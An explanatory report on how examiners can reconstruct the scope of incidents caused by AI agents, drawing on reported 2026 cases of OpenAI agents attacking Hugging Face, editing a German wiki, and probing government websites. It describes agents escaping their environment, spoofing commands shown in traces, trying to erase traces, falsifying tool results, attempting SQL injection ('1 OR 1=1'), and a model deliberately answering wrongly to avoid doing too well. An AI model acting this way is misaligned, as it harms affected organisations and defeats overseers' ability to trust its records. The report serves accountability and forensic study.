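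Concealment is different because whoever hides an opening from one record has a reason to hide it from the other. If an agent switched off the file server's log and its own trace one night, then opened 300 more files, the two lists would still contain 200 and 180 openings with 150 in common. The estimate would still be 240, but the true total would be 540, and the examiner couldn't tell this from the lists.

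A dishonest vendor could also make its list look complete. If the payroll company sent its 180 entries first, the vendor could discard its own list and return the same 180. Because the lists would overlap completely, the formula would give a total of 180 with nothing missing. The two sides can prevent this by exchanging fingerprints of their lists before either shares its entries.

A third list, perhaps from a tool server run by another company, would let the examiner check for some kinds of dependence between the first two. Among the openings on the third list, she could see whether those on the vendor's list were more likely than the rest to be on the file server's too. If they were, the estimate of 240 would probably be too low. She still could not estimate how many openings were made by a route that none of the three systems recorded, such as an old backup of the employee files on a server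 that kept no logs.

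## Whether outsiders can read the records correctly

Suppose the payroll company's expert now has every trace from March, complete and unaltered. She still has to use them to count employees' files, and the fifth premise is that she does this correctly. Some mistakes are easy to avoid, such as counting the Khan search as one file because it was one tool call. Others are harder to spot, because agents' software writes traces to keep a run going, not for outsiders to read months later.

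### Why a full trace can still mislead

Many traces are far too long to read. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the traces that Wijk and colleagues examined at OpenAI were often many millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading. Even if each trace were only a million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them.

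Agents that work together also develop private shorthand. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the answer to their task by a forbidden route, because they expected the scoring program to fail them for it. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. The investigators never worked out what "binding the forge" meant. Misreading a name can change the reported scope of an incident by leaving an agent off the list of those that acted.

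A tool result also depends on the state of another system when the agent calls the tool. If the results of the Khan search are missing from the trace, the expert could repeat the search in May. But if the payroll company has since hired two more people called Khan, she will get 33 files. She would need to search a backup of the employee files from the day of the run. The investigators at OpenAI could not do this for the earliest trace they saw, from 26 June. It shows an agent discovering a message board, but OpenAI attests that it erased that board on 6 July.

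The agent's account of a result may be wrong too. As agents lost access to systems on 13 July, one of them got an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. An examiner who trusted its reasoning might record an outage instead of a loss of access.

The command shown in a trace may not be the command that ran. In one trace, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. Instead, it printed "SPOOFTEST" without pausing, because a hidden program had intercepted the command. Agents later developed a version that let them run any command while the trace showed a different one. The setup steps stayed visible earlier in the trace, but a reader who started in the middle could miss them.

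### Reading with AI

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing a tree of others. The roughly $400,000 of free credits paid for this work. OpenAI also raised their rate limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The investigators ran twelve searches, which they call sweeps, over the full set of traces. In each sweep, the model read every trace in sections, picked out entries that showed a particular behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated them from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their findings. The sweeps produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of traces themselves, but acknowledge that in practice they had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

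The figure of about 700 attackers came from one of these sweeps, which counted agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed login details. Wijk and colleagues don't give an error rate for the figure. The count is good evidence that hundreds of agents took part, but a narrower definition could produce a smaller number. The definition mattered a lot in another sweep, which found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their traces. Earlier estimates with looser criteria had put the share at around 50%.

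The investigators caught several errors by the AI analysts, some only after a long delay. One analyst omitted a large amount of data from an early draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of traces. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that failed when checked.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the view of the agent they were reading about. One agent in the attack used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, which it labelled "isolated diagnostics". The AI analyst that reported this did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was above all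 "very credulous".

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, to the extent a model can have one, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading the agents' traces might make the model more inclined to collude with them. A model from another company could have provided a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product read its confidential traces.

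Wijk and colleagues reply that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. They also believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. The estimated reading time supports their claim about feasibility, but it doesn't make the analysis more accurate. The findings that depend most on an AI analyst's judgement, such as how well the agents coordinated, therefore deserve the most caution.

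The payroll company's question takes less judgement to answer. If the tool results contain file numbers, an ordinary program can extract them and remove duplicates, and the expert can check the output against a few traces she has read herself. She would need an AI reader mainly for file openings that don't follow a standard format, such as those made by a script the agent wrote.

### Measuring an AI reader's mistakes

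An expert who does use an AI reader can measure how often it goes wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, set out four principles for doing this. They wrote them for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but the principles work for incidents too:

1. Decide what the analysis has to establish. If the aim is to find a rare and serious act, such as deleting a database, the search should miss as little as possible, because people can weed out the few false alarms. A count suffers from both misses and false alarms.
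2. Check that the log contains what the question requires. Nobody can judge whether an agent broke its instructions without seeing all of them.
3. Write a rubric, meaning an explicit rule for labelling each case, and compare the AI's labels with people's labels on cases that played no part in writing the rule.
4. Measure how the labels relate to outcomes, but don't claim that one thing caused another without an experiment or something close to it.

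τ-Bench Airline is a set of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. Researchers checked the tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of them, including database errors, ambiguous instructions and official answers that broke the airline's own policy. Without the faulty tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded in all five attempts at a task rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Someone who looked only at the original scores would have blamed the agents for failures that the test caused.

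They also compared other readers' lists of faulty tasks with their own.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Share of flagged tasks that were faulty (precision) | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team at Amazon, by hand | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The AI readers missed very little but raised many false alarms. An examiner who knows both rates can correct for them:

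```
estimated true count = flagged × precision / recall
                     = 35 × 0.66 / 0.92
                     = about 25
```

The formula gives the right answer here because the rates come from the same 50 tasks. In a real investigation, the expert would have to estimate them from a sample that people had checked, and recall is the harder one to estimate. Suppose an AI reader flags 300 of the vendor's 40,000 traces but should also have flagged one in every 400 of the rest, or about 99 traces. If the expert checks 300 unflagged traces at random, she has a 47% chance of finding none of those 99.

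Asking a second model is a poor substitute for having people check. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged the same 29 tasks. Since GPT-5 found only 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, at least six of those 29 were false alarms shared by both models. The human readers, the Amazon team and Kirgis and colleagues, gave the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so the hand check is itself a judgement that another careful team might dispute.

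Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that AI readers bring back the problem they are supposed to solve, because someone must then evaluate the evaluator. They answer that looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed stretch of text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be an unreliable agent and still a competent reader. The investigation at OpenAI only partly supports this. A sweep designed to find falsified tool results found them in at least 96 traces. But it missed some clear cases, probably because the falsification happened in background programs that were hard to follow, and an earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsification entirely. AI readers therefore seem more dependable when the evidence is in one place, as the record of a file being opened usually is.

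### Rebuilding the times

The traces at OpenAI had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators made their own estimates.

Agents sometimes learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and assumed the steps between them were evenly spaced in time. If message 40 in a trace is known to be from 09:00 and message 60 from 09:20, this method puts message 50 at 09:10. But if the first step after 09:00 was a search that took 15 minutes, the true time would be about 09:17.

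The method was tested by hiding one known time, estimating it from other known times nearby, and comparing the estimate with the hidden time. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

Those results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the tests mostly covered places with many known times nearby. For an independent check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions. The ten fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes. Wijk and colleagues still expect some times to be wrong by hours, especially near the start or end of a trace. In one case, a falsified result appeared to predate the message board, and they suspect a wrong time, a trace in the wrong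 order or a classification mistake.

How much these errors matter depends on the question being asked. If two agents shared the account agent-01, the payroll company's expert could work out which agent opened which file by matching the exact times in the file server's log to the estimated times in the traces. An error of 12 seconds would not matter if the agents worked on different days. If both opened files in the same minute, she might attribute some files to the wrong agent, but the total number of files would be the same.

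### What a chain of thought is evidence of

Examiners often use the chain of thought to decide what an agent was trying to do. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The model writes its reasoning before it acts.
2. The reasoning contains what actually drives the action.
3. The model does not shape the text to mislead whoever reads it.
4. The reader understands the text.

A trace shows an agent's reasoning before its tool call, but that order doesn't prove that the reasoning led to the call. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' reasoning mentions what influenced them. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are old by now, and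 a hint in a quiz is a much smaller influence than a plan that takes days to carry out. Still, the experiment shows that a chain of thought can look complete and leave out something that changed the result.

Training can also teach a model to hide its reasons. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and continued to cheat. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and their sweep found no agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer. This is some reassurance about these traces, but a sweep that relies on what agents write would have trouble finding an agent that had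 learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning.

There is also good evidence that a model's chain of thought can reveal what its answers don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" because doing too well would count against it. From the score alone, an evaluator would have concluded that the model didn't know the answers. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and nobody could have told from the answer that it had considered this. An incriminating chain of thought deserves more weight than an innocent one, because a model has little reason to invent a plan to cheat but might omit a real one.

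The weakest premise in the investigation at OpenAI is that the reader understood the records. The conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scoring rests partly on an AI analyst's labels for 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analyst labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' traces. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or traces for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Nearly all of these agents had written about the scorer, but that does not establish that they would have left Hugging Face alone without that interest.

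Examiners can count what the agents did without being certain of their motives. To establish scope, an examiner should rely on actions and their effects: the tool call, its result and, where one exists, the log of the system that the agent touched. Agents do not always carry out the plans they write down, so a count of stated intentions can include actions that did not happen or cannot be confirmed. One agent at OpenAI built a program to send information about the scorer back to the message board, then decided the risk to its own task was too great and deleted the program minutes before submitting. Another wrote that it would honour a promise to disable its own target, but the investigators could not confirm whether it did.

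The chain of thought is still a very good guide to where to look. If the payroll agent wrote "the other account can open these faster", the expert should ask for that account's logs, whether or not the sentence explains the agent's behaviour. If the logs show that the account opened no files, she adds nothing to the count for that sentence. If the agent opened 40 files that its reasoning never mentioned, she still counts all 40.

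### Rerunning the model

Examiners can test a suspected motive or cause by running the model again. They can start the task from the beginning, resume it from a chosen point in the trace, or change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes. Kirgis and colleagues require this last kind of experiment before anyone claims a cause.

Reruns vary, so a single one proves little. Suppose the payroll agent searches by surname in 40% of runs when a ticket lacks staff numbers. One rerun would have a 60% chance of looking normal, and ten reruns would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of all looking normal. A surname search in one rerun would show that the agent can behave this way, but not how often.

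The expert could instead run the original ticket 20 times, then another 20 times with staff numbers added. If the agent opened unnecessary files in 15 of the first 20 runs and one of the second 20, the missing staff numbers would very probably be a cause. She could then search the March records for other tickets without staff numbers.

For a fair test, the vendor needs the same model version, standing instructions, tools and settings, and a copy of the employee files as they were at the time of the incident. An incident with many agents is much harder to recreate. An agent rerun alone would not have the message board with its 1,200 participants, and Hugging Face has since revoked the access that the attackers used. If the agent behaved well in the rerun, the reason might be that there were no other agents to join.

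At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't try any of this with HPIM, the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. With access to it, they could have tested, for example, whether its agents would still have attacked Hugging Face after learning that the scorer did not read their traces. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but its behaviour would not establish what HPIM would have done.

OpenAI reported encrypting HPIM, so it may be able to restore the model for a later test. A vendor that deletes an old version after an upgrade can never test it again. The payroll company could ask its vendor to keep the March version and its settings as long as it keeps the March logs.

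## What can be established without the developer's records

If the vendor refuses to let anyone see its traces or rerun its model, the payroll company still has its own file server, but an affected party without a contract may not know whom to ask. In 2026 several organisations in that position, and researchers with no special access, learned a good deal about OpenAI's agents from records OpenAI did not control. They found it easier to show what had happened than to identify whose agents had done it.

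### From a log line to a company

Say the payroll agent also looked up the 12 employees in ticket 881 on a pension provider's public website. The provider's server log might contain 12 lines like this one:

```
9 March 09:20:41 | 203.0.113.7 | search: surname=Khan | page found | "Mozilla/5.0"
```

The line records the time, the visitor's network address, the page requested, the outcome and the name the visiting software sent. It is good evidence that somebody searched for Khan. The name is weak evidence of which software visited, because any program can send any name.

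The provider can use the pattern of requests to judge whether the visitor was an agent. Hundreds of searches a minute suggest a program, and a new approach after every error message suggests an agent rather than a simple script. The provider can also look up the address in a public registry to find out whose agent it was. But the registry will often name a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers, and only the cloud company knows which customer was using the address at 09:20.

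The visitor's search terms can reveal more. Twelve surnames can appear in 479,001,600 different orders, so if the searches follow the ticket's order, and that order isn't alphabetical, coincidence is a very poor explanation. The provider has never seen the ticket, so somebody at the payroll company or the vendor would have to compare it with the searches.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | Why it may not identify the company |
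|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | The website's operator | Each request, with its time and address | The address may belong to a cloud company or another go-between |
| Account record | The service where the agent signed up | The email address used and the account's activity | The mailbox may be a temporary one |
| Page history | The website, and often the public | What the agent wrote, and under what name | Anyone can invent a name |
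| Scanner or web archive | The service that opened the page for the agent | The page requested and what came back | The public copy may not show who asked |

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had its own servers' logs and recovered others from an outside computer that the agents had taken over as a base. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, explains how the agents got in and moved between systems, and how the company investigated with the help of GLM 5.2, an open-source language model. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the main result, which is that the company recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, almost 108 hours.

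The figure of 17,600 is a minimum because it covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. It also doesn't show how many agents took part. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", while the investigators on OpenAI's premises counted about 700. Commands that many agents send from one captured computer can look like the work of a single intruder. Without the chains of thought, Hugging Face also thought the motive was to steal the test's solutions. The investigators later disputed this.

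Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login details and learned that they had already been revoked. Although Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack, it was linked to OpenAI's agents only through this exchange.

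Anyone could have collected part of the evidence, because the agents stored files in public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security company, describes two Hugging Face repositories where agents stored tools and stolen files. The company listed 544 items and retrieved 510. Their upload times span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the attack's duration, and much of the activity in those hours went through other channels. People can learn a lot from the files about how the agents worked, but nobody could estimate the size of the whole attack from them.

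Outsiders were still adding to the account in late September, a month after OpenAI and the investigators published their reports. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which used only public information, reports that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack workspace for information about their test, ignored a warning from the company and tried to remove traces of their work.

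### The German wiki

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They found about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents' timed task involved looking up facts on the web. They were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them, but they discovered that they could edit the wiki with the same kind of request a browser uses to fetch a page. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

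The wiki's edit history made the investigation possible. Its administrator had been deleting the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt most of them from saved edits. Gestión's *Investigación*, a story from the news agency EFE, reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. If they counted agents by name, an agent that used two names would be counted twice.

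The record is incomplete because DseWiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. The researchers also did not have the agents' chains of thought, so they could see what the agents told each other but not what the agents were thinking. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

They had three main reasons for suspecting OpenAI:

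- Some agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses.
- Addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped editing on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited.

The names are weak evidence, especially since the agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators. The Azure figure is less conclusive than it sounds. If one Azure customer ran all the agents, nearly all their edits would come from Azure whichever customer it was, so thousands of edits are little better evidence than the first few. The visits are much better evidence. Few people had reason to look at an almost abandoned wiki in June, and the editing stopped a day after the first OpenAI-related address appeared. But they show only that somebody at OpenAI probably knew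 about the activity, not that OpenAI ran the agents.

OpenAI initially told EFE that it was reviewing the findings. It objected to calling the episode a hack and did not confirm that the agents were its own. It later confirmed publicly that the agents were its own. OpenAI and the researchers agree that the episode was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Once the posts were public, other investigators searched other sites for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as those about cancer rates in Iowa, according to Reuters. Their counts of affected sites differed, and Reuters could not verify each one, but everyone it interviewed agreed that there were more than ten. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported a similar number on 9 September.

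### Transluce and the government websites

Transluce, an independent research lab, looked at services that open web pages on a visitor's behalf. One was urlquery, which checks suspicious links by opening them in its own browser and publishing a report. Agents with restricted internet access could ask urlquery to open a page and then read the report. The target site's server log would normally show urlquery's address instead of the agent's, so the log is less useful for attribution. However, urlquery's public reports preserved many of the requests.

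*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed tens of thousands of these requests. It found activity from 6 March to 16 September, with weaker signs in November 2025. In three cases, agents that failed to get data by ordinary means tried to break in. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two more cases from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. Some of the details below come from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

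| Target | Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | Evidence of whose they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Seven attempts to find a weakness | No direct link to the wiki agents |
| Data USA, a source of US public data | 28 May | Twelve requests containing attacks | Targets, tactics and timing shared with the wiki agents |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Failed attacks, then a public file taken from a test server | Targets, tactics and timing shared with the wiki agents |
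| US Department of Education | 17 June | A basic attack among more than 200,000 requests | "oai" tags in more than 10,000 requests |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 13 attacks among 899 requests | Similar tactics and dates only |

An agent asked the Department of Education's website for state number "1 OR 1=1". This is a basic SQL injection, in which a visitor adds text to a search so that the database treats it as part of a command. Since 1 always equals 1, a badly built website would return the records of every state. The attempt failed, and a department spokesperson told the press it had not affected the department's services.

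Almost all the requests with "oai" tags matched a single question in DeepSearchQA, Google's set of difficult web searches. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment. The match makes it very likely that the agents were doing a research task and had not been told to hack anything. It doesn't identify their operator, since any company can use DeepSearchQA. The tags point to OpenAI. Anyone could have added them, but an imitator would have had little reason to do so in June, before researchers had reported anything about these agents.

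*OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the websites of the Department of Education, the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission during testing. Cable and colleagues also found aggressive but less serious activity at the White House, several other federal bodies and agencies in five states. They found no case in which agents obtained non-public information.

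They did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. Like the other agents, the agents there were looking for obscure facts, in this case divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and they used the same archive in the same months. But another company's agents could find the same route if given a similar task and similar restrictions. According to Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты пытались взломать правительственные сайты США и Канады*, OpenAI responded that it was studying the reports and had given Canadian officials a preliminary explanation. This response neither confirms nor denies that the agents were OpenAI's.

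### Private accounts and temporary mailboxes

Public reports from urlquery cover only public scans. Users with an account can make scans private, and Transluce found that on 14 June agents created a disposable email inbox and tried to register an account with it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out successful attacks in private scans or through other services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026).

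Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, reported on 1 October that agents had opened private accounts. Its investigators spent 48 hours examining public data and found that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more websites between March and September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* describes some of the agents' methods. They combined urlquery with httpbin, a tool for testing web requests, to imitate a full browser. They also sent data out through ntfy, a service that sends notifications to phones, possibly because they couldn't download it directly.

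Outsiders can't learn everything an agent did through private accounts and temporary mailboxes by searching more public data. If an agent registers with a mailbox that expires, makes its scans private and later deletes them, outsiders may see only the registration. The company that runs the scanner might still have the account's records, and OpenAI might have the agent's trace. An examiner with only the public data can't tell whether the account made two scans or 2,000, or whether any returned private files.

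The gap doesn't prove concealment. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, thought the agents might have been deliberately covering their tracks. But *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*, a Yeni Şafak article relaying a Financial Times story, reports that the firm could not tell whether they meant to hide or were only working around the limits of a test. An agent with nothing to hide will also create an account if it needs one to use a service.

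OpenAI told the Financial Times that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks" and that it was notifying organisations when it found potential effects on their systems. In that statement, it neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 55. The SEC said the agents had accessed no private information. The CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond to the newspaper.

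### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed files it should not have been able to reach on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to Mint, the government described the agent as a model in training that was researching public medicine online. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said it had accessed both public and non-public files. Officials said the portal contains statistics, not individuals' medical information, and that the agent had not compromised the underlying Medicare systems.

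OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The public heard about two weeks later.

During a delay of 84 days, an affected party can lose the evidence it needs to check the developer's account. If the portal's server kept its logs for 30 days, the record of 18 June would have been deleted by 18 July, nearly eight weeks before the notice arrived. The agency would then have OpenAI's list of files but nothing to compare it with. If the server kept its logs for six months, the agency could count the files itself.

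The delay has two parts: the time until OpenAI discovered the access, and the time from then until it told the government. A long first part would suggest weak monitoring, and a long second part would suggest slow disclosure. Both periods depend on when OpenAI's staff first knew, which the portal's logs can't show. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal messages and alerts to check any date the company gave. (Whether a company has a legal duty to notify sooner is a separate question.)

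### Checking OpenAI's review

Outside counts are best read as minimums. Outsiders had counted about a dozen sites by early September, but OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late that month. The company's months-long review of its agents' contacts with other websites should eventually reveal cases that left no public trace.

An organisation that receives a notice can compare it with its own logs, if they still exist. One that hasn't received a notice can search the datasets published by Transluce and the wiki researchers for its web address. Neither can check the total, because only OpenAI's data would include all the cases. Adding the 55 sites to the 100 organisations wouldn't give a reliable total, since some may be on both lists.

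Outsiders could, however, test how much the review misses. They could ask each of Asymmetric's 55 sites whether OpenAI had contacted it. If 44 had heard from the company, the notices would have reached 80% of a group that OpenAI did not choose. The other 11 might include sites that OpenAI had found but considered unaffected, so OpenAI would also have to disclose how many sites it had identified without notifying. The result might also be too flattering, because agents that leave public traces are probably easier for OpenAI to find as well. (Capture–recapture has the same weakness.)

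OpenAI told Reuters in September that its review had so far found nothing matching the attack on Hugging Face in "severity or scale", according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. A single comparable case would refute this, and an affected party might be able to supply one. To support the claim, someone would have to examine the review itself, including the search terms and the cases that OpenAI dismissed.

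### Would agent identifiers help?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if each agent told websites whose it was. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for this purpose, and digital signatures could make them hard to fake:

1. The developer publishes a public key under its own name.
2. When an agent visits a website, software signs the request with the matching private key. The signature covers the website's name, the time and a number for that run.
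3. The website checks the signature with the public key and stores it in its log.
4. If something goes wrong, the website sends the run number to the developer, which finds the trace.

Including the website's name and the time stops someone from copying the signature onto a request to another site or reusing it later. The run number would let the pension provider tell two agents apart without learning anything about the payroll company's employees.

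Websites would still need a directory showing which company is responsible for each key. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* shows what part of this directory might look like. It names OpenAI, L.L.C., a Delaware company, as the legal entity responsible for a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a directory of products would have missed it. Keys should therefore belong to companies and cover their internal tests too.

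An agent acting outside its permissions may send requests by a route where nothing signs them. If it asks urlquery to open a page, urlquery receives the agent's identifier, but the target receives urlquery's request. If it uses stolen login details from a computer it has taken over, its requests appear to the target to come from the owner of those details. The wiki researchers also found agents using Tor and IP addresses from two other cloud companies, Amazon and DigitalOcean.

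Developers could reduce the problem by signing requests at the edge of their network, on a machine the agents can't control. That works only if all traffic passes through it, and in July agents found a way out that OpenAI had not intended. Services such as urlquery could also require an identifier and pass it on to the sites they visit.

A missing identifier would prove very little. People's browsers wouldn't carry one, so a visitor without an identifier could be a person, an older program or an agent that had escaped its restrictions. A website could block every visitor without one, but it would lose most of its human visitors.

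The "oai" tags in the Department of Education requests happened to work a little like identifiers. They stayed in the requests sent through the Portuguese archive because they were part of the web address that the agents asked it to open. A signed tag in the same place could stay in too, but an agent that can write its own web addresses can leave the tag out.

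## What disclosure can expose, and ways to limit it

The developer's traces could fill most of the gaps that outside records leave, but they also contain information that somebody has good reason to keep private. The trace of the Khan request includes 31 employees' salaries and bank details, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login details. A developer that refuses to share its records will usually cite confidentiality, which can mean any of six interests, including its own and those of people it could hurt through careless disclosure.

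| What a trace may expose | Who bears the harm | What the objection justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The people in the files | Redaction, for examiners who don't need names |
| Other customers' secrets | Those customers | Redaction for the payroll company, but not for an authority |
| Live passwords and keys | The owners of the accounts | A delay of hours or days, then redaction |
| Unpatched security flaws | Everyone who runs the software | A delay with an end date, for the technical details only |
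| The developer's trade secrets | The developer | Redaction, or reading on site |
| The developer's legal position | The developer | Withholding its lawyers' advice, but not the logs |

### What each objection is worth

Personal data is fairly easy to protect when an auditor is counting the files an agent opened, because file numbers are enough for the count. The payroll company already has its employees' details, and the auditor can work with a code in place of each name, but the redaction software must always give the same employee the same code. If it blacks out every name, the auditor can't tell 31 employees' files from one file that the agent opened 31 times.

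The codes must also be hard to reverse. Suppose the vendor replaces each employee number with its hash. An auditor could hash all 10,000 possible numbers in less than a second and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into every hash prevents this, provided the auditor doesn't have the key. Even then, a salary, job title and start date may together identify a person.

If the same fault led the agent into the files of the vendor's other customers, the vendor owes them confidentiality too. That is a good reason to hide their names from the payroll company, but not to refuse a regulator, who may be the only outsider able to determine the full scope of the incident.

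If a trace contains a working password, a thief can use it within minutes, so the vendor should have it replaced before any outsider reads the trace. The account's owner needs to know at once. Once the old password stops working, its presence in the trace is a weak reason to withhold the trace.

Security flaws take longer to fix. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July through a previously unknown vulnerability. Someone could use a full trace of such an escape to repeat it. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, and a similar deadline would suit traces. In the meantime, the AI developer can still tell affected parties which of their systems the agents reached. Those parties can then check their own logs without knowing how the flaw works.

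The vendor's legal position is the weakest of the six grounds. If the true number of files is 900, the payroll company may sue and use the log as evidence. But the agent's actions caused that harm to the vendor, and the vendor can't reasonably ask its customers to bear it instead. US law generally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice private, but not the underlying facts, such as which files an agent opened.

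A stronger version of this objection is that companies may disclose less about future incidents, or keep fewer logs, if they expect every voluntary disclosure to end up in court. But voluntary disclosure hasn't produced much of this evidence anyway. Ezell and colleagues point out that current incident databases depend on it and usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

### The case for keeping raw reasoning private

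Developers guard the raw chain of thought more closely than anything else in a trace. One serious reason is that a rival with enough examples of a strong model's reasoning could train its own model to reason similarly at much lower cost. Tool calls and final answers are less useful for this because they leave out the steps in between.

Privacy may also keep a model's reasoning truthful. A developer that expects the reasoning to appear in newspapers and courtrooms has a motive to train the model to make it look presentable. The experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues suggests that the model might then hide its intentions, and everyone would lose one of the best warning signs of misbehaviour. This is probably the strongest argument for secrecy, because that loss would harm outsiders as much as the developer.

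The reasoning can also repeat private data the model has read, or include dangerous details that the final answer omits. A redactor would have to understand the text to find all of this material. Once a rival has copied the reasoning, the company can't undo the leak the way it could change a stolen password.

These worries are more than a pretext. METR (2026), which argues for more access, sorts the data it holds into four classes and puts hidden chains of thought in the third, "sensitive model access". The only more sensitive class covers matters such as training processes, release dates and developers' internal incidents.

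But all of these arguments are much stronger against publishing the reasoning than against letting an examiner read it. OpenAI accepted that difference in August, when it let investigators read raw reasoning in its offices but limited what they could quote. A rival can't train on text that stays in those offices. Reading the reasoning after an incident doesn't change how the model was trained, although a developer that fears embarrassing extracts might still be tempted to train its next model to produce reasoning that looks better.

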